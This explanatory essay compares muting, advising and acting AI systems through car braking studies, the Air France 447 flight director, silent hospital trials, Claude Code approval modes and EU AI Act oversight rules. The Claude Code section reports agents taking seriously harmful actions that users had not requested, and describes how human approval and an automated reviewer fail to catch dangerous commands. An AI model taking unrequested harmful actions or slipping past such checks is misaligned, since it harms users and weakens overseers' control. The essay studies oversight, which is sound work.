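Nobody has yet randomly granted and removed an AI teammate's right to act to measure the effect on the team. Other fields come closer to such a test because they use machines that do the same job either by advising or by acting. Some cars only warn of a collision, while others also brake. Airline pilots can disconnect the autopilot and keep its guidance on the screen. Hospitals run AI models on real patients without showing anyone the results, and programmers choose whether an AI agent needs approval before each step.

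### Collision warnings and automatic brakes

Forward-collision warning alerts a driver who is about to hit the vehicle ahead. Automatic emergency braking also applies the brakes. A car with only the warning is like a muted AI because it leaves the braking to the driver.

*Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems* (Cicchino, 2017) compared police-reported crashes in 22 US states from 2010 to 2014. For most systems, it compared cars that had the optional system with cars of the same model that didn't. One low-speed braking system was standard on two Volvo models, so Cicchino compared those with similar luxury cars. That system worked at up to 19 miles per hour and braked without warning the driver first.

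| Change in the rate of | Warning only | Low-speed braking only | Warning and braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting the vehicle ahead | −27% | −43% | −50% |
| Hitting it, with injuries | −20% | −45% | −56% |
| Hitting it, with injuries to third parties | −18% (marginally significant) | −44% | −59% |
| Being hit from behind | −13% | −12% | +20% |

Of every 100 crashes in which a car with neither system would hit the one ahead, 73 remain with the warning alone and 50 with both the warning and automatic braking. Removing automatic braking but keeping the warning would therefore increase these crashes by 46%. Crashes with injuries would rise by 82%, from 44 to 80 for every 100 that occur with neither system, and those that injure third parties would double. The warning alone provides about half of the full reduction in crashes, but only about a third of the reduction in injury crashes. One likely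 reason is that automatic braking makes some crashes milder when it doesn't prevent them.

These are rough estimates of how much automatic braking adds, because the cars with only a warning and the cars with both systems came partly from different makers. Later studies of cars with crash prevention systems have also found reductions of up to 50%, but an average can hide situations where the systems work less well. Cicchino and Kidd (2024), in *Are front crash prevention systems less effective at preventing rear-end crashes*, examined more than 160,000 crashes to see whether this happens when the vehicle ahead is a truck or a motorcycle.

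The last row of the table shows a drawback of acting. Cars with both systems are hit from behind more often than unequipped cars. Suppose unequipped cars have 100 crashes in which they hit the car ahead and 100 in which they are hit from behind. With the warning alone there would be 73 + 87 = 160 crashes, and with both systems there would be 50 + 120 = 170. The warning alone does slightly better on this count, but the count treats all crashes as equally bad, and the extra crashes would probably become rarer if the cars behind could also brake automatically. Cicchino estimates that fitting every vehicle with both systems could have prevented almost a million US rear-end crashes in 2014.

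The main lesson for teams is that muting a reliable AI can do serious harm even when people still get its warnings. Automatic brakes matter most when the driver has failed to react, so the outcome is likely to be very bad if the brakes don't act either. When a team mutes a reliable AI on a tossup, it loses the warning too.

But the crash figures don't justify giving the buzzer to an AI with a mediocre record. Automatic braking does only one thing, in one kind of emergency, while an AI teammate can be wrong in many more ways and may act when its teammates would have done well by waiting.

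### Guidance that came back after the autopilot disconnected

An autopilot flies the aircraft, while a *flight director* shows pilots how to fly the path the computers have calculated. On an Airbus A330, it usually appears as two crossbars on each pilot's main display. One shows whether to raise or lower the nose, and the other whether to bank left or right. When the bars form a centred cross, the aircraft is on the calculated path. A pilot who disconnects the autopilot and follows the bars takes over the last of the four stages of automation but leaves the choice of path to the computers.

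On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447 from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic with 228 people on board. The BEA, the French air accident investigation agency, reconstructed what happened in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

Ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The speed readings no longer matched, so the autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected and the flight director's crossbars disappeared. The autopilot would stay off until a pilot pressed a button. But nobody had switched the flight director off, so its crossbars came back on their own whenever enough of the readings had agreed for about a second.

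They disappeared and returned several times, once for 53 seconds. Before the failure, they had guided the pilots to hold their cruising altitude. Within half a minute, they were guiding them to maintain a climb, first at 6,000 feet per minute and later at 1,400. The display showed the mode change in a separate place, and the crew never called it out.

The stall warning sounded four seconds into the 53-second period. An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle to provide enough lift, and the remedy is to lower the nose. When the warning sounded, however, the crossbars indicated that the nose should be raised slightly.

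The BEA considers it likely that the bars influenced the pilot. It suggests that their disappearance made them more credible, because guidance that vanishes when the data are bad seems trustworthy when it returns. But elsewhere it says it isn't certain that the crew followed the bars. The flight recorder hadn't stored their position, so the investigators had to calculate it. They also list many other factors, including the pilots' lack of training in manual flying at high altitude.

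Airbus's procedure for unreliable airspeed told pilots to switch off the flight director as well as the autopilot and automatic thrust, which amounts to excluding the system rather than muting it. The crew never called for that procedure. The BEA recommended that regulators consider requiring pilots to turn the flight director back on manually. It also recommended that the flight director's bars either disappear or give suitable guidance during a stall warning.

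An A330's flight controls normally prevent a stall even if the pilot holds the stick fully back. When the speed readings failed, the aircraft also lost this protection and kept only the stall warning. The warning then sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it. Pilots in earlier incidents had tended to dismiss such warnings as false.

Later the warning became misleading. Below a measured speed of 60 knots, the system treated its readings of the wing's angle as invalid and stopped the warning, although the aircraft was still stalling. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning resumed. On at least two occasions, the pilot seems to have responded by raising the nose.

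The reason for muting an AI therefore matters. If it is acting badly because its data are wrong, its advice probably depends on the same data, and the team should exclude the AI until someone has fixed the data. If advice disappears during a fault, it should return only when a person restores it, and the display should clearly show anything that has changed. The display should also distinguish "no problem found" from "no usable data".

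The pilots hadn't chosen to disconnect the autopilot, and they had seconds to take over amid several alarms. Quizbowl teams can decide calmly between questions whether to mute the AI. Bad data are also less of a danger in quizbowl, where the AI has the whole question on a bonus.

### Silent trials in hospitals

In a *silent trial*, a hospital runs an AI model on current patients but hides its output from the clinicians who treat them. The model is excluded because it can neither advise nor act, but the hospital still collects evidence through a form of shadow scoring.

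A silent trial changed what one hospital team was prepared to use. *The silent trial* (Kwong et al., 2022) tested a model that predicts which infants with a swollen kidney have an obstruction. The model's AUC is the probability that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen infant with an obstruction than to one without. The AUC was 0.90 in earlier tests but fell to 0.50 in the silent trial, which is no better than guessing.

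The researchers found that the new patients differed in age and in which kidney was obstructed, and that the image format had changed. After they corrected for these differences, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further sets of silent trial data. If the hospital had introduced the original model because of its excellent first score, clinicians would have received worthless predictions.

Hiding a model's output also prevents it from affecting the outcomes used to measure its accuracy. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a trial at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London, where a model predicted how long heart patients would stay. For six months in 2024, the researchers stored its predictions for 1,052 admissions without showing them to clinicians. If doctors had seen a prediction of three days, they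 might have planned to discharge the patient on the third day, which would have made the model look more accurate than it was.

Hospitals can use the results of a silent trial to choose a model's settings as well as to accept or reject it. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, researchers in the UK's National Health Service ran an AI on chest X-rays without showing radiologists its findings, then used the results to configure the system and prepare its safety documents.

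Researchers still have no standard way to run these trials. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites a 2026 review by Tikhomirov and colleagues, who found that researchers use different terms, report their trials differently and have no formal guidance. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* also found little direct evidence of how hospitals monitor, adapt and retire models in routine use.

A quizbowl team that scored a muted AI's buzzes in this way would have far fewer cases than a hospital. If an AI is right 70% of the time, its measured accuracy over 1,052 cases will usually be within about 3 percentage points of the true figure. Over 20 tossups, the margin is about 20 points. A silent trial also can't show how people would use the advice. They may ignore an accurate model or follow it too readily, so the team would still need a second trial with the advice visible.

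### Approval modes for software agents

Programmers have several settings between muting an AI agent and giving it full control. The names vary from product to product, but the main options are these:

| Mode | What the agent may do by itself | What a person decides |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only or planning | Read files and propose changes | Whether to make any changes |
| Manual approval | Read files and prepare each step | Whether to allow each command or edit |
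| Standing permission | Run the kinds of command the user has approved | Whether to allow anything else |
| Automated review | Take any step that a checking program allows | What to do when the agent can't find an acceptable alternative |
| No prompts | Take any step | When to interrupt |

Read-only mode is the closest to a mute, and manual approval amounts to a chance to override every action.

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked for approval before running commands or changing files. Anthropic found that users grew tired of the requests and stopped paying close attention (*How we built Claude Code auto mode*).

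Experienced users let an AI agent run without approval more often than new users do, but they also interrupt it more often. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. New users interrupted the agent in 5% of its turns, and experienced users in about 9%.

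Anthropic interprets this as a shift in supervision from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction. People also interrupt for reasons other than catching a mistake. They interrupted to correct the agent or supply missing technical context in 32% of cases, and because it was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%.

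Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by the summer of 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let the agent run certain commands without asking. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. 62% of users had either turned off permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the prompts off.

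When the agent asked for approval, users approved 97% of individual actions but only 61% of its plans. Most of the actions were probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. To test how carefully people read the requests, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one request per session with a clearly dangerous command.

The testers rejected the dangerous command only 13.6% of the time, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated reviewer, a separate model that checks each action, blocked 89% of the same commands. People caught six of the commands it let through. Using both would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.6%, so human approval would have added less than one percentage point.

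Anthropic was testing its own product, and people may be more careful with their own code than with a paid exercise. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested. But users chose their own modes, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

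Automated review became the default on most of Claude Code's individual and small-team plans in August 2026. If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, and the agent can't make progress, the program automatically returns to manual approval. A team could use a similar rule to mute an AI after a set number of errors, without anyone having to propose it.

Participants in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* often wanted an AI to carry out much of a task while they kept the final say. The Claude Code figures suggest that approving every small step gives people little real control. A team would probably do better to review one plan, or the AI's record at halftime, than to confirm dozens of routine actions.

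The comparison with quizbowl has limits because players can't take back a buzz. Programmers can often test an agent's work and undo its mistakes, which makes it safer to watch and interrupt than to approve every step in advance.

### The right to override or stop an AI in EU law

The European Union's AI Act will require some of these controls for high-risk AI systems, such as certain systems used in employment, education and access to essential services. Under *Article 14*, in the European Commission's online edition of the text as amended in July 2026, the people overseeing such a system must be able to decide not to use it, to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to halt it in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. The design must also help them stay aware that they may rely on it too much.

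These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that came into force a few days earlier postponed them (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

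Article 14 therefore covers exclusion and overrides, but it doesn't specifically require a mute. A stop button might switch off the advice along with the action, so a designer who wants people to keep the advice has to provide a separate way to do that.

The article comes closest to requiring a mute for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have each verified it, although EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Two checks can still miss most errors if people don't do them carefully. Two reviewers working independently who each caught 13.6% of errors, like the testers in Anthropic's study, would together catch about 25%. Trained staff who examine a few matches closely should do much better than testers clicking through routine requests.

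The requirement for a safe state is harder to meet in some settings than in others. When a quizbowl AI is muted, its teammates can play on. An aircraft still needs someone to fly it when the autopilot disconnects, so disconnecting is safe only if a person is ready to take over.
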